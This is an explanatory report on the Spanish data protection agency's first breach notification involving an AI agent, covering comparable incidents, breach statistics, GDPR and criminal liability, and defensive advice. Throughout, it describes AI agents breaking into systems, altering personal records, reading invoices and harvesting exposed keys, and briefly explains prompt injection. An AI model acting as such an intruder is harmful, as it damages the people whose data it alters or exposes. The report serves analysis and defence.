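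Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quoted DIVD's reasons for blaming an agent. The intruder decided on a new step after every action, very fast and with sloppy logic, and at one point spoiled its own attack. It also left comments that explained so much that they made the investigators' job easier. DIVD released a tool that other organisations could use to check their logs for the same intruder. This is far more information than the public has about the Spanish case, and it comes from people who know hacking well.

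At first it was unclear whether anyone had directed the attack, because an agent might have gone beyond the limits of a test of its abilities. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that DIVD identified the software in November as ARTEX. ARTEX is a publicly available framework for penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Many intruders have used ARTEX without permission, so it now seems more likely that someone directed the attack.

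#### The European Commission, October 2026

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October, but did not disclose it until Politico broke the story on 19 November. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" and said the attackers had misused a publicly available tool, as Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reported. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, but Regnier did not name it or say who was responsible.

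The known harm is mostly disruption. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reported about ten days of problems, mainly with staff systems for salaries, leave and medical expenses.

The harm to personal data is less certain. Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a breach affecting some of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) omitted "as a whole" from the quotation, making the denial appear complete. Regnier's statement that the attackers used AI is stronger than an unexamined notification because it followed an investigation, but he gave no technical evidence for it and did not say how much the AI had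 done by itself.

#### How the Spanish case compares

The Spanish case has the weakest public evidence of the five. Anthropic had the model's records for one of the other attacks, and in the remaining three the victim has been publicly named and has confirmed the intrusion. The AEPD's account has neither kind of evidence. The harm in the Spanish case is also the hardest to compare, because the number of people affected is unknown.

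The Spanish attacker could have used ARTEX too, but the AEPD has not mentioned it in connection with the case. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. ARTEX can work with various language models, presumably including a "well known" one, but so can almost any agent. The Spanish attack may also have happened before August.

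### Why notifications to the AEPD have risen

The AEPD received 3,027 breach notifications in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,271 in the first half of 2025. From January to August it received 4,556, more than two and a half times the 1,728 it received in the same months of 2025. These totals alone don't show whether AI agents contributed to the increase.

According to Telecinco, the agency's own explanations are the March incident at a single processor and the breaches involving hotel booking software. These explanations do not mention AI agents.

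The monthly figures fit the explanation for March. The AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) for that month shows that 235 of the 765 online notifications placed the origin of the breach inside a processor, compared with 46 of 502 in the April report. Organisations also classed 270 breaches as accidental in March and 144 in April, so the processor's incident may not have been an attack.

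The hotel breaches help to explain why notifications stayed high afterwards. The AEPD received 696 in May 2026 and 518 in June, according to its June report, but no more than 287 in any month from June 2025 to February 2026. Outsiders were behind many of the hotel breaches. The agency has explained where they got in but not which tools they used. A few could have used AI agents without the statistics showing it, but nothing the agency has published suggests that they did.

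#### Altered data

Regardless of AI's role, the Spanish case is unusual because the intruder reportedly changed personal data. In June, organisations reported 20 integrity breaches, in which data is altered, and 418 confidentiality breaches. The proportions were similar in the other months, including January (AEPD, *informe brechas enero 2026*, 2026).

| Month (2026) | Online notifications | Confidentiality | Integrity | Integrity as a share of notifications |
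| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 204 | 196 | 12 | 5.9% |
| March | 765 | 731 | 18 | 2.4% |
| April | 502 | 462 | 12 | 2.4% |
| June | 477 | 418 | 20 | 4.2% |
| July | 888 | 863 | 40 | 4.5% |

The share of integrity breaches was lower in July than in January. It might have risen during the year if agents had been altering records in large numbers. This is only weak evidence that they were not, because the monthly counts are small, many organisations never notice that a record has changed, and an attacker with an agent may only want to copy data.

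### What can one notification show?

One case in 4,556 notifications is about 0.02%. That rate is unreliable because there could easily have been no cases or three by chance.

Statisticians often model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events in a period is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. A 95% range for λ leaves out the values that would make a count of one very surprising:

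- At the lower limit, the chance of seeing one or more cases is only 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.025.

- At the upper limit, the chance of seeing one or none is only 2.5%. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 5.57.

Dividing both limits by 4,556 gives a range of about 0.0006% to 0.12% of notifications, or one in 180,000 to one in 820. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower. The data are therefore consistent with agents being almost absent from Spanish notifications, but also with a rate that would produce five or six cases in eight months on average.

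They show even less about change over time. The AEPD had no such case in the first eight months of 2025 and at most one in the same months of 2026. Even if such cases made up the same share of notifications in both years, a single case would have had a 73% chance of falling in 2026, because 4,556 of the 6,284 notifications did.

#### Problems with the count

The case may not belong in the January to August total. If the notification arrived in September, the count up to August would be zero, and the same method would give an upper limit of about 0.08%.

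Some notifications also update an earlier one instead of reporting a new breach, as 185 of the 477 online notifications did in June. The Poisson model assumes that cases occur independently, but an attack on one processor can affect many controllers at once.

In Belgium, an attacker using an AI agent stole data on residents and staff of 82 Flemish municipalities from a single service provider, according to the security firm Secutec, whose findings Lahousse relayed in November. If a similar attack in Spain led to 82 notifications, one attacker would raise the share involving agents from 0.02% to nearly 2%.

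A more serious problem is that the count includes only attacks in which the victim recognised an agent and told the AEPD. Nobody has published the share of attacks this covers in Spain. If it were one in 50, an invented figure, the true number would be about 50, or 1.1% of notifications. That is about nine times the upper limit of the Poisson range, which allows for chance but not for missed cases.

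The AEPD's monthly statistics would not reveal the missing cases, because they have no category for AI. This suggests the notification form does not ask about AI directly, although the agency could be collecting answers it doesn't publish. If the form doesn't ask, an organisation has to volunteer that AI was involved when it describes the incident. Some organisations won't know that it was, and others may not think it matters.

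### Is attackers' use of agents growing?

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which reports regularly on how attackers use AI, published better evidence of a trend shortly before the AEPD's post. The May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers continuing to move from early AI-enabled operations to using generative models on an industrial scale. The third-quarter edition, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers the misuse of Google's own Gemini models and of other companies' tools.

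In that edition, Google reported that attackers were moving from basic prompting to more autonomous uses of AI in live operations, which left defenders less time to respond. The findings cover espionage groups, cybercriminals and influence operators (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Some attackers were also stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing. Help Net Security added that attackers were automating vulnerability scans, credential theft and troubleshooting.

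Google can see much more than a national data protection agency can. Its May report drew on break-ins investigated by its subsidiary Mandiant, activity in Gemini and its own research. Google has done this several times, so it can compare one period with another. But its view is partial, because organisations that hire Mandiant are not a random sample of victims, and Google presumably knows less about attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines. It also sells security services, so it has some reason to emphasise the threat. Its findings are good evidence that attackers are using agents more, but they don't show what percentage of Spanish breaches involve agents.

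Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Organisations in several sectors reported incidents, some of which interrupted services or led to break-ins. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the centre stressed that the attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness and that the main change was speed.

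Lahousse wrote in late November that Switzerland's cybersecurity centre had received its first reports of attacks with AI agents, from several organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. In every case the centre knew of, the attacker had got in. Organisations are much more likely to investigate and report a successful attack than a failed one, so these reports are weak evidence of how often agents succeed.

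Some of the increase may come from organisations getting better at recognising these attacks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, published a warning about ARTEX in early November, and organisations that know what to look for will find more cases even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Counts of the software don't depend on victims noticing an attack, so they avoid this problem. On 23 November the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security risks, found about 4,200 publicly reachable installations of 15 attack frameworks. The Swiss centre said the number of reachable agents of this type had almost doubled since October. An installation isn't an attack, and some of these presumably belonged to legitimate testers, but such a fast rise is hard to explain by better recognition.

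The low cost of such attacks is another reason to expect more of them. The security firm SOCRadar examined a server that a French-speaking criminal had used to run an agent. Lahousse reported that the agent had attacked 19,979 installations of one business program and taken over 1,093 of them. By the criminal's own accounts, the language model had cost about $27, or about two and a half cents per successful break-in.

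### No trend, but no longer theoretical?

Pérez Bes of the AEPD wrote that the notification did not establish a statistical trend, but was a significant sign that AI-supported attacks were no longer a theoretical risk and had begun to affect real personal data.

The two conclusions are compatible, because a single real case proves that something happens even if it reveals little about how often. But the AEPD had not yet checked whether this case was real. "AI-supported" is also a loose description that would cover AI-written phishing messages, which the agency acknowledged were not new.

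The AEPD was right that the risk from AI agents was no longer theoretical, because the attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025 and the one on Taiwan had already shown it. The AEPD would have been right even if the Spanish organisation had mistaken an ordinary hacker for an agent.

After the Dutch attack, Xataka went further than the AEPD and wrote that the Spanish and Dutch cases were already a trend. Two cases announced within a fortnight, one of them unverified, were weak evidence of a trend. By the end of November, the claim looked correct for Europe as a whole, mainly because of the British and Swiss reports and the count of attack software, but no comparable figures exist for Spain.

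## What does the law require of the organisation, the attacker and the regulator?

The organisation has the same legal duties whether the intruder was an AI agent or a person. The GDPR required it to have adequate security before the attack and to handle the breach properly afterwards. Spanish criminal law applies to the attacker. The legal position of the company behind the language model is much less clear.

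### What the organisation had to do

- Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk.

- Article 33 requires a controller to notify the authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay.

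- Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, also without undue delay, if the risk to them is likely to be high.

- Article 33 also requires the controller to keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to notify.

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when the attacker gets in. European regulators take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. An intruder could therefore be in a system for months without the organisation missing the deadline, though such slow detection might suggest poor security.

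Nights and weekends count. Suppose that an invented company, unrelated to the Spanish case, finds that someone has tampered with its customer records:

| Time | Event | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 4 June 2026, 23:00 | Monitoring software flags an unusual login. | The company should look into it, but doesn't yet know whether personal data are involved. |
| Friday 5 June, 10:00 | A technician confirms that an outsider has changed customers' addresses. | The company is now aware of a breach, and the 72 hours begin. |
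| Monday 8 June, 09:00 | The company files an initial notification with a rough estimate of the number of people affected. It doesn't yet know how the intruder got in. | The notification is on time, with an hour to spare. |
| Tuesday 9 June, 15:00 | Logs show that the intruder also opened invoices containing bank details. The company concludes that the risk is high and writes to its customers the same day. | Article 34 sets no fixed number of hours, only "without undue delay". |
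| Friday 26 June | The company completes its notification with the final numbers, the cause and the repairs it has made. | The GDPR allows a controller to provide information in stages. |

If the company had waited until Monday afternoon, it would still have had to notify and give reasons for the delay. Nobody outside the AEPD and the Spanish organisation can tell whether that organisation notified on time, because the date it discovered the breach is not public.

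A notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. The GDPR does not require the controller to identify the attacker's software. The Spanish organisation may have mentioned the AI agent simply to describe what happened.

An organisation that misjudges the risk can be fined. According to the AEPD's annual report for 2025, the appliance company Cecotec learned from Spain's cybersecurity institute that a database of more than a million records, matching its own, was for sale on the dark web. Cecotec did not tell the people affected because it considered that the risk to them was not high. The agency fined it €100,000 under Article 33, €100,000 under Article 34 and €890,000 for its security failings.

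The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the notification deadline to 96 hours and to require notification only when the risk is high. Under that rule, an organisation that considered the risk moderate could have recorded the AI-agent breach internally without notifying the AEPD, which might then never have learned of it.

### What altered data add to the risk

Controllers assess the risk of a breach by how likely it is to harm people and how serious the harm would be. The GDPR requires them to consider alteration of data, as well as loss and unauthorised access.

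Copied data mostly harm people when someone misuses them, but altered data can also do harm when the organisation relies on them in good faith. A hospital could give a patient the wrong drug because an allergy has disappeared from a record, or a shop could send a refund to the wrong bank account. This can happen long after the intruder has gone, and even if the intruder changed the record by accident.

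The risk is much larger if the organisation doesn't know what changed. It can correct 50 records it knows were altered, but if the intruder could have altered any of 100,000, it can't safely rely on any of them until it has checked them all.

The controller doesn't have to notify the people affected under Article 34 if it has taken measures that remove the high risk to them. Restoring a good backup may be enough, but the wrong data may already have spread to other systems, or someone may have acted on them. Article 34 also makes an exception for data that an intruder can't read, such as encrypted files. This exception is little help here because an application normally decrypts data for whoever has logged in, and an intruder can damage a record without being able to read it.

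People are often good at spotting errors in their own records, which is a reason to tell them about a breach even in a borderline case. The AEPD has not said whether the Spanish organisation told the people affected.

### Analysis, investigation and sanctions

Crónica Central's *La Agencia de Protección de Datos investiga la primera brecha de seguridad* (2026) told readers in its headline that the agency was investigating the case. The AEPD had promised only an analysis. These are separate stages in the agency's procedure:

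1. The agency's technology division carries out an initial analysis of the notification.
2. If that analysis turns up objective grounds for a closer look, the agency's president can order an investigation. Inspectors then establish what happened and who was responsible.
3. If they find signs of an infringement, the agency can open a sanctions procedure, in which the organisation can defend itself. The procedure may end in a fine, a reprimand or no penalty.

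The AEPD gives every notification an initial analysis, so its promise to analyse this one is not a sign that it suspects the organisation of anything. The agency treats prompt notification as evidence of diligence, and failing to make a required notification is an infringement.

The AEPD can also order a controller to tell the people affected, which it did six times in 2025, or to improve its security. After a breach at the energy company Holaluz, it imposed fines and gave the company three months to show that it had adequate security.

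#### How often does a notification lead to a penalty?

Besides receiving 2,765 notifications in 2025, the AEPD carried out 61 investigations and 77 sanctions or reprimand procedures related to breaches, up from 36 and 30 the year before. Dividing 77 by 2,765 gives 2.8%, but this isn't the chance that a notification leads to a procedure, because the two counts may not concern the same breaches:

- Cases take a long time. Across all subjects, the average investigation took 381 days and the average sanctions procedure took another 210, so many of the procedures from 2025 must concern older breaches.

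- People affected by a breach can complain to the agency, which may open a case even if the organisation never notified.

- One attack can produce several procedures. The AEPD fined both Orange Bank and Santander Consumer Finance in connection with Marktel, a contractor that had suffered a ransomware attack.

The share of notifications that the agency passed on for investigation is a better guide, and it was only 0.4% (11 notifications). The chance is probably higher for the AI-agent case, since the agency thought it important enough to publicise, but the published facts don't establish a severe breach or carelessness.

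If the AEPD had opened an investigation on the day of its post and both stages took the average time, a decision would come around April 2028.

### How large could a fine be?

The maximum fine for infringing Articles 32 to 34 is €10 million or 2% of the organisation's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AEPD often also applies Article 5, which makes secure data handling a basic principle and has a maximum of €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would face maximums of €40 million and €80 million. For a small company, the fixed amounts are the maximums, though any fine must be proportionate.

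Actual fines are usually far lower. The AEPD fined Banco Inversis €10,000 for a breach that affected about 45,000 people and possibly around two million more. But it fined the telecoms company Xfera Móviles €4 million after a cyberattack, even though Xfera had notified both the agency and the people affected. Notification therefore does not protect an organisation from a penalty for poor security.

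The agency's annual report gives two totals for breach fines in 2025, €19.8 million and almost €10 million. The higher figure is more plausible because four of the breach fines listed in the report add up to €10.36 million.

Spanish law also lets organisations reduce a fine by accepting responsibility and by paying early. The sports retailer Sprinter's fine, for a breach affecting four million people in Spain, appears in the report as both €2.6 million and €1.56 million. The lower figure is exactly 40% less, which fits two reductions of 20%.

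If the organisation in the AI-agent case is a public body, it will probably not be fined, because Spanish law generally limits the penalty for public bodies to a formal declaration that they broke the rules.

### Can the victim of a crime be at fault?

An organisation can be the victim of a crime and still have broken the law by having poor security. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). It was the first judgment to deal specifically with the GDPR's security requirements, according to *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements and Assessing the (In)Appropriateness* (2024).

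In July 2019, the media revealed that attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and that personal data had appeared online. More than six million people were affected. One of them, known as VB, sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the EU court how to interpret the GDPR.

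The EU court held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk and does not assume that they can eliminate it. It also lets them show that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved otherwise.

But the controller has the burden of proof, so the tax agency had to show that its security was appropriate. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its value if people like VB had to prove what had gone wrong inside someone else's computer system.

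A national court must assess the measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks, including how likely and how serious they are, and then asks whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the kind of data involved. It must examine what the controller did and how well it worked, not just what the controller intended. An expert's report can help, but a court can't treat it as always necessary or as sufficient on its own.

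The five steps that the AEPD described could have happened even if the organisation was careful. It might have required a second proof of identity and repaired known flaws promptly, but fallen victim to a flaw that nobody had known about. It might instead have been careless, letting anyone with a password change customer records and leaving a known flaw open for a year. The organisation would need to produce evidence such as its risk assessment, repair records and test results to show which description fits.

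#### Compensation

According to eucrim's summary of the ruling, *ECJ*, the controller may have to compensate people even though an outsider carried out the attack, unless it proves that it was not responsible for the damage. People's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Cybercrime* (2023), but a national court must check that the fear is well founded.

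These claims could add up to much more than a fine. If all six million people in the Bulgarian case had claimed €510 and won, the total would have exceeded €3 billion, but only several hundred sued.

To impose a fine, the AEPD would have to establish that the organisation had at least been negligent, not just that it had failed to prove its security was good. Nine days earlier, in a case concerning the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the same court held that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

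### Do attacks with agents raise the standard?

The ruling on the Bulgarian tax agency left open what counts as "appropriate" in a particular case. European Law Blog (2024) described the court's reasoning as sparing and more cautious than its Advocate General's, who advises the court before it decides. Authorities and national courts can therefore largely decide for themselves whether AI agents change the standard.

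AI agents arguably raise the standard of security the GDPR requires, because Article 32 ties security to risk, and risk depends partly on likelihood. If agents make attacks cheaper and more frequent, measures that were adequate in 2023 may no longer be. The GDPR also requires controllers to review their measures and update them where necessary. According to Telecinco, Pérez Bes argued that automation can substantially change the likelihood, speed and reach of an incident, so a risk analysis that mentions malware or unauthorised access only in general terms is no longer enough. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, which affects both the state of the art and the cost of meeting it.

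There are also good arguments against a higher standard:

- The AEPD itself says that AI does not create new threats but makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable. If the agent got in through an ordinary weakness, the organisation should have dealt with it anyway.

- Cost is part of the legal test. A small charity can't be expected to watch its systems all night just because agents don't sleep.

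- A regulator should judge security by what the organisation could have known at the time. The attack happened before the AEPD's post, and a blog post doesn't create new legal duties in any case.

The standard is probably rising, mainly for how quickly organisations must detect intrusions and fix known flaws. This may make little difference to the Spanish organisation. If it neglected basic precautions, it would have been at fault under the old standard too. Otherwise, the AEPD would need to explain why an organisation of its kind should have been ready for an agent. Anthropic had been reporting such attacks for a year by the summer of 2026, so a large company could hardly have called them unforeseeable, though a village council could do so more plausibly.

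The agency can also penalise an organisation for not assessing its risks properly. In the Santander Consumer Finance case, it held that a controller can't choose its security measures without a specific risk analysis. An organisation that has never considered automated attacks will find it harder to show that its measures were appropriate, even if they were.

### Who answers for the attack?

The person who used the agent is responsible for the attack under criminal law. Software can't commit a crime in Spain, any more than a crowbar can. Three offences in the Spanish Criminal Code are especially relevant:

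- Article 197 bis covers anyone who bypasses security measures to enter an information system without authorisation, "by any means or procedure". That wording is broad enough for an AI agent. The penalty is six months to two years in prison.

- Article 197.2 covers anyone who, without authorisation, accesses private personal data or alters them to someone's detriment. The penalty is one to four years in prison and a fine.

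- Article 264 covers serious, unauthorised damage to or alteration of someone else's data, if the result is also serious. The penalty is six months to three years in prison.

Prosecutors would need to know what the agent changed. Misspelling a few street names would probably not be an offence under Article 264, though the break-in could still be a crime under Article 197 bis.

Someone who tells an agent to break into a system intends the break-in, even without choosing every step. Intent would be harder to prove if the attacker had only wanted to read invoices and the agent had altered records without being told to. Spanish criminal law punishes carelessness only where the criminal code expressly provides for it. But Spanish courts also treat knowingly accepting a likely result as a form of intent, and a prosecutor could argue that anyone who uses an agent to enter someone else's system accepts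 that it may do damage.

Intent also separates this case from the AI companies' test incidents. IT Masters Mag noted that the intrusions by Anthropic's agents could have led to convictions under computer crime law if a human had carried them out. But the people running the tests would be hard to convict of an offence that requires intent.

The AEPD can't prosecute anyone for these crimes. That is a matter for the police, prosecutors and courts, and they would first have to identify the attacker, who may be in another country. No criminal investigation has been announced.

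### Does the model's provider have any duties?

EU law does not make a provider automatically responsible when a customer uses its model to commit a crime. Spanish criminal law punishes people who supply hacking tools, but only if they intend to facilitate these offences and the program was designed or adapted mainly to commit them, which would not be true of an ordinary general-purpose model.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 includes offensive hacking among those risks. A provider that ignored that risk altogether could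 therefore be in breach of the Act and face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AEPD has not named the model in the Spanish case, so it is impossible to say which of these duties applied to it. A "well known" model may not be powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

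Even with the name, several questions would remain unsettled:

- It is unclear whether one customer's attack is a "serious incident" that the provider must report. The definition includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But it refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a model that helps an attacker as instructed has arguably not malfunctioned.

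- The Act does not specify how effective safeguards against misuse must be. One successful attack is weak evidence that they were inadequate, for much the same reason that one breach doesn't prove a controller's security was poor.

- If the attacker downloaded the model, its developer could only have built in safeguards before release, and users can often remove those.

The AI provider also has no obvious duty to warn the victim. A processor must tell its controller about a breach, but the provider was working for the attacker, not the organisation. Anthropic notified affected organisations in the 2025 espionage case, but EU law doesn't appear to have a general rule that would have required it to. If the agent ran on a provider's servers, the contents of the invoices may have passed through them too, and it is unclear what legal duties the provider would then have to the people named in the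 invoices.

Suing the provider for compensation would be difficult. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, but only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover any model used in this attack.

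## What did the AEPD tell organisations to change, and would it have helped?

According to Constantin, Pérez Bes wrote that attackers' use of AI agents should prompt an "immediate review" of how organisations protect their systems and data. Most of his advice is ordinary good practice, and some of it could well have stopped the attack or limited the harm. But the AEPD has not said what protections were in place, so the organisation may already have been following this advice.

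### The four consequences

Pérez Bes drew four consequences from the notification, according to Telecinco's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (2026):

1. Organisations should explicitly include attacks that AI assists or carries out in their risk analyses, because automation can change an attack's likelihood, speed and reach.
2. They should review their response times. A procedure designed for manual attacks may be too slow for an agent that examines many systems at once, tries several ways in and adapts quickly.
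3. They should protect identities and credentials more tightly. An agent that obtains an account, key or token with excessive permissions can reach several services before anyone notices unusual behaviour.
4. They should not depend on manual intervention alone. Human supervision is still indispensable, but it needs support from detection, containment and response that work fast enough. Containment means limiting what an intruder can reach, for example by suspending an account.

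Naming AI in a risk analysis helps only if the organisation changes something as a result. Suppose a clinic checks its booking system's logs every Monday because it assumes an intruder would need a week to explore the system. If it considers an AI agent that needs only an afternoon, it has a reason to check the logs daily or have software check them.

Javier Candau, a deputy director general at Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN), gave a reason to include AI. He said in Telecinco's *La inteligencia artificial abre una nueva etapa en la ciberseguridad* (2026) that more than half of the attacks in Spain now involve AI that assists the attacker or acts autonomously. The report does not explain how the centre counted these attacks. The figure could include attacks in which AI only wrote a phishing message, so it isn't an estimate of how many attackers use agents.

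More specific evidence supports the advice on credentials. Microsoft detected AI agents searching for exposed keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and taking data from its cloud service, according to OKdiario's *Protección de Datos cuenta el caso de un usuario*. The outlet put the time between a forgotten key and the theft at five minutes, so an employee who notices the mistake an hour later is probably too late to prevent the theft.

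#### The fundamentals

Pérez Bes also listed precautions that he said remain as important as before. In Help Net Security's translation, organisations should understand how they use personal data, collect and keep only what they need, limit access, fix vulnerabilities, control suppliers and prepare to respond.

An attack on Renfe, Spain's state railway operator, shows the risk from connected organisations. Renfe said the intruders came through compromised servers at Adif, which manages the rail network, and reached limited user data, mainly names and email addresses (Dima, 2026, *Renfe, operatorul feroviar public din Spania, atacat cu AI*). According to Telecinco's *Adif y Renfe sufren el primer ciberataque con IA* (2026), the connection apparently had too little security because Adif was considered a safe source. Spanish media reported that the attackers used AI, but Renfe has not confirmed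 it.

In November, Telecinco identified Renfe as the victim in the notification the AEPD had announced, probably by mistake. The Renfe attack became public on 25 September, 11 days after the AEPD's post, and Renfe described access to names and email addresses rather than altered records or invoices. The AEPD has not linked the two cases.

### The CCN's guide on offensive AI

Much of the AEPD's advice had already appeared in a guide from the CCN, the part of Spain's intelligence service that specialises in protecting information systems. The CCN published the guide, BP/36, on 24 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cryptologic Centre adopted good practices against the offensive AI model*. "Offensive AI" means using AI to support or carry out attacks.

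The CCN's main finding was that attackers were already using offensive AI in live campaigns. Stackscale's *Offensive AI forces companies to rethink continuous security* reports that the CCN warned of a "collapse of the vulnerability cycle", in which someone can exploit a flaw almost as soon as they identify it. Organisations have traditionally relied on the time between discovery and exploitation to test and install fixes.

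As Help Net Security summarised them, the CCN's recommendations were stronger basic controls, faster vulnerability management, tighter identity protection, closer oversight of suppliers and better governance of the agents an organisation uses. Stackscale described some of the practical changes:

- An organisation should test its security throughout the year, because an annual penetration test can't show whether a flaw has appeared since.

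- It should decide which flaws to repair first by considering whether attackers can really exploit them and how important the affected system is, as well as their general severity score.

- It should authorise emergency measures in advance. The person on duty at night could then isolate a system or cancel credentials without first finding a manager.

Stackscale sells hosting services and also uses its article to argue for the kind of infrastructure it offers, so some of the more detailed measures may be the company's own additions. The three measures above fit the CCN's main finding because each shortens the time between a flaw appearing and somebody dealing with it.

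If the attack took place after June, the organisation could have read the guide beforehand.

### Would the advice have stopped the attack?

#### The first search and the login

If the "generic files" that the agent searched first contained a password or key, the organisation could have prevented that part of the attack by storing its credentials elsewhere.

The most relevant measure for the login is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Whether it would have worked depends on how the agent logged in:

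| What the agent may have used | Would multi-factor authentication have stopped it? |
| --- | --- |
| A stolen or guessed password | Probably, unless the attacker also had the second proof. |
| A stolen access token | Usually not, because systems issue tokens after checking the user's identity. Tokens that expire quickly limit the damage. |
| A key that one program uses to connect to another | Usually not, because a program can't type in a code from a phone. Narrow permissions and regular replacement of keys are more useful. |
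| An account the attacker had opened as an ordinary customer | No. The attacker would have been the legitimate user of the account. |

The AEPD found that missing multi-factor authentication was one of the factors that most helped attackers break in with stolen credentials in 2025, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025*. This is good evidence that the weakness is common among victims of serious breaches. It doesn't show how many attacks multi-factor authentication prevents, because the agency did not compare organisations with and without it.

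#### The flaw in the application

Patching means installing a fix for a known flaw, so it doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker has found. If the application was a commercial product with an update available, prompt patching would have stopped this stage of the attack. If the organisation had written the application itself, it would have had to find the flaw through its own testing, because no outside company would have supplied an update.

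Some evidence suggests that organisations need to patch faster than they used to. Juan Luis García Rambla of the technology company Izertis said in El Español's *Juan Luis García Rambla (Izertis)* (2026) that attackers now exploit an estimated 28% of "zero-days" within 24 hours of publication, up from less than 2% in the past. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before a repair is available or before anyone has had time to install it. He did not give a source for the estimate, and his company sells security services. The estimate also shouldn't be applied to every published flaw, because attackers never exploit most of them.

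Still, if the estimate is roughly right, monthly updates are a poor defence against the most dangerous flaws. An organisation that updates its software every 30 days will fix only about one flaw in 30 within a day of its publication, even if the fix is available immediately.

Giving each account only the permissions it needs (least privilege) can limit the damage from an unknown flaw. But the flaw in this breach may have let the agent bypass the application's permission checks. In that case, narrow permissions would have helped only if another part of the system, such as the database, enforced them separately.

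#### The altered records

An organisation can make unauthorised changes harder by separating permission to read a record from permission to edit it. It can also ask for confirmation of sensitive changes. If someone changes a customer's bank details, for example, the organisation can email the customer at their existing address so they have a chance to object.

Change logs and backups could have made the alterations much easier to reverse, though they would not have prevented them. Suppose a company makes a backup on Sunday night. An intruder alters 300 records on Wednesday, and staff make 2,000 legitimate changes before anyone notices on Friday. Restoring the backup would undo all 2,300 changes. With a log of the old and new values, the company could reverse the intruder's 300 and keep the rest.

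The log would have to distinguish the intruder's changes from those of the employee whose account the intruder was using. The company would also need to store the log where the intruder couldn't edit it. The Spanish organisation knew that personal data had changed, so it presumably had a log, an earlier copy or complaints from the people affected. Whether the organisation could identify every change is not public.

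#### The invoices

The relevant measures are limiting access and minimising data, because backups don't help once an outsider has read an invoice. Spanish businesses have to keep invoices for several years for tax and accounting purposes, but they can move older ones out of the application that staff or customers use every day. If a company with six years of invoices kept only the latest year in the application, an intruder there would find about a sixth as many.

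A limit on how many invoices one account can open in an hour would have helped if the agent tried to copy thousands, but not if it opened only three.

#### Detection and containment

Faster detection could have helped at any stage after the login, depending on how long the agent was in the system. If it finished in ten minutes, probably only an automatic response would have been fast enough. If it was there for a week, an employee who read the logs every morning might have caught it. The case would then be weak evidence that organisations need automatic defences.

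### Does AI create new threats?

The AEPD says AI adds speed, scale and adaptability to known techniques rather than creating new threats. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said much the same in March 2026, according to El Español's *Seis horas son suficientes para que agentes de IA planifiquen y ejecuten* (2026). This view fits the Spanish case well, because intruders were searching for flaws, logging in and changing records long before language models existed.

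The claim goes too far as a general rule. Using an agent exposes an organisation to prompt injection, a threat it wouldn't face without AI. The attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email that it reads. *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), the Spanish original of the AEPD's February guidance on agents, includes prompt injection among the threats. Pérez Bes presumably meant only attacks on ordinary systems.

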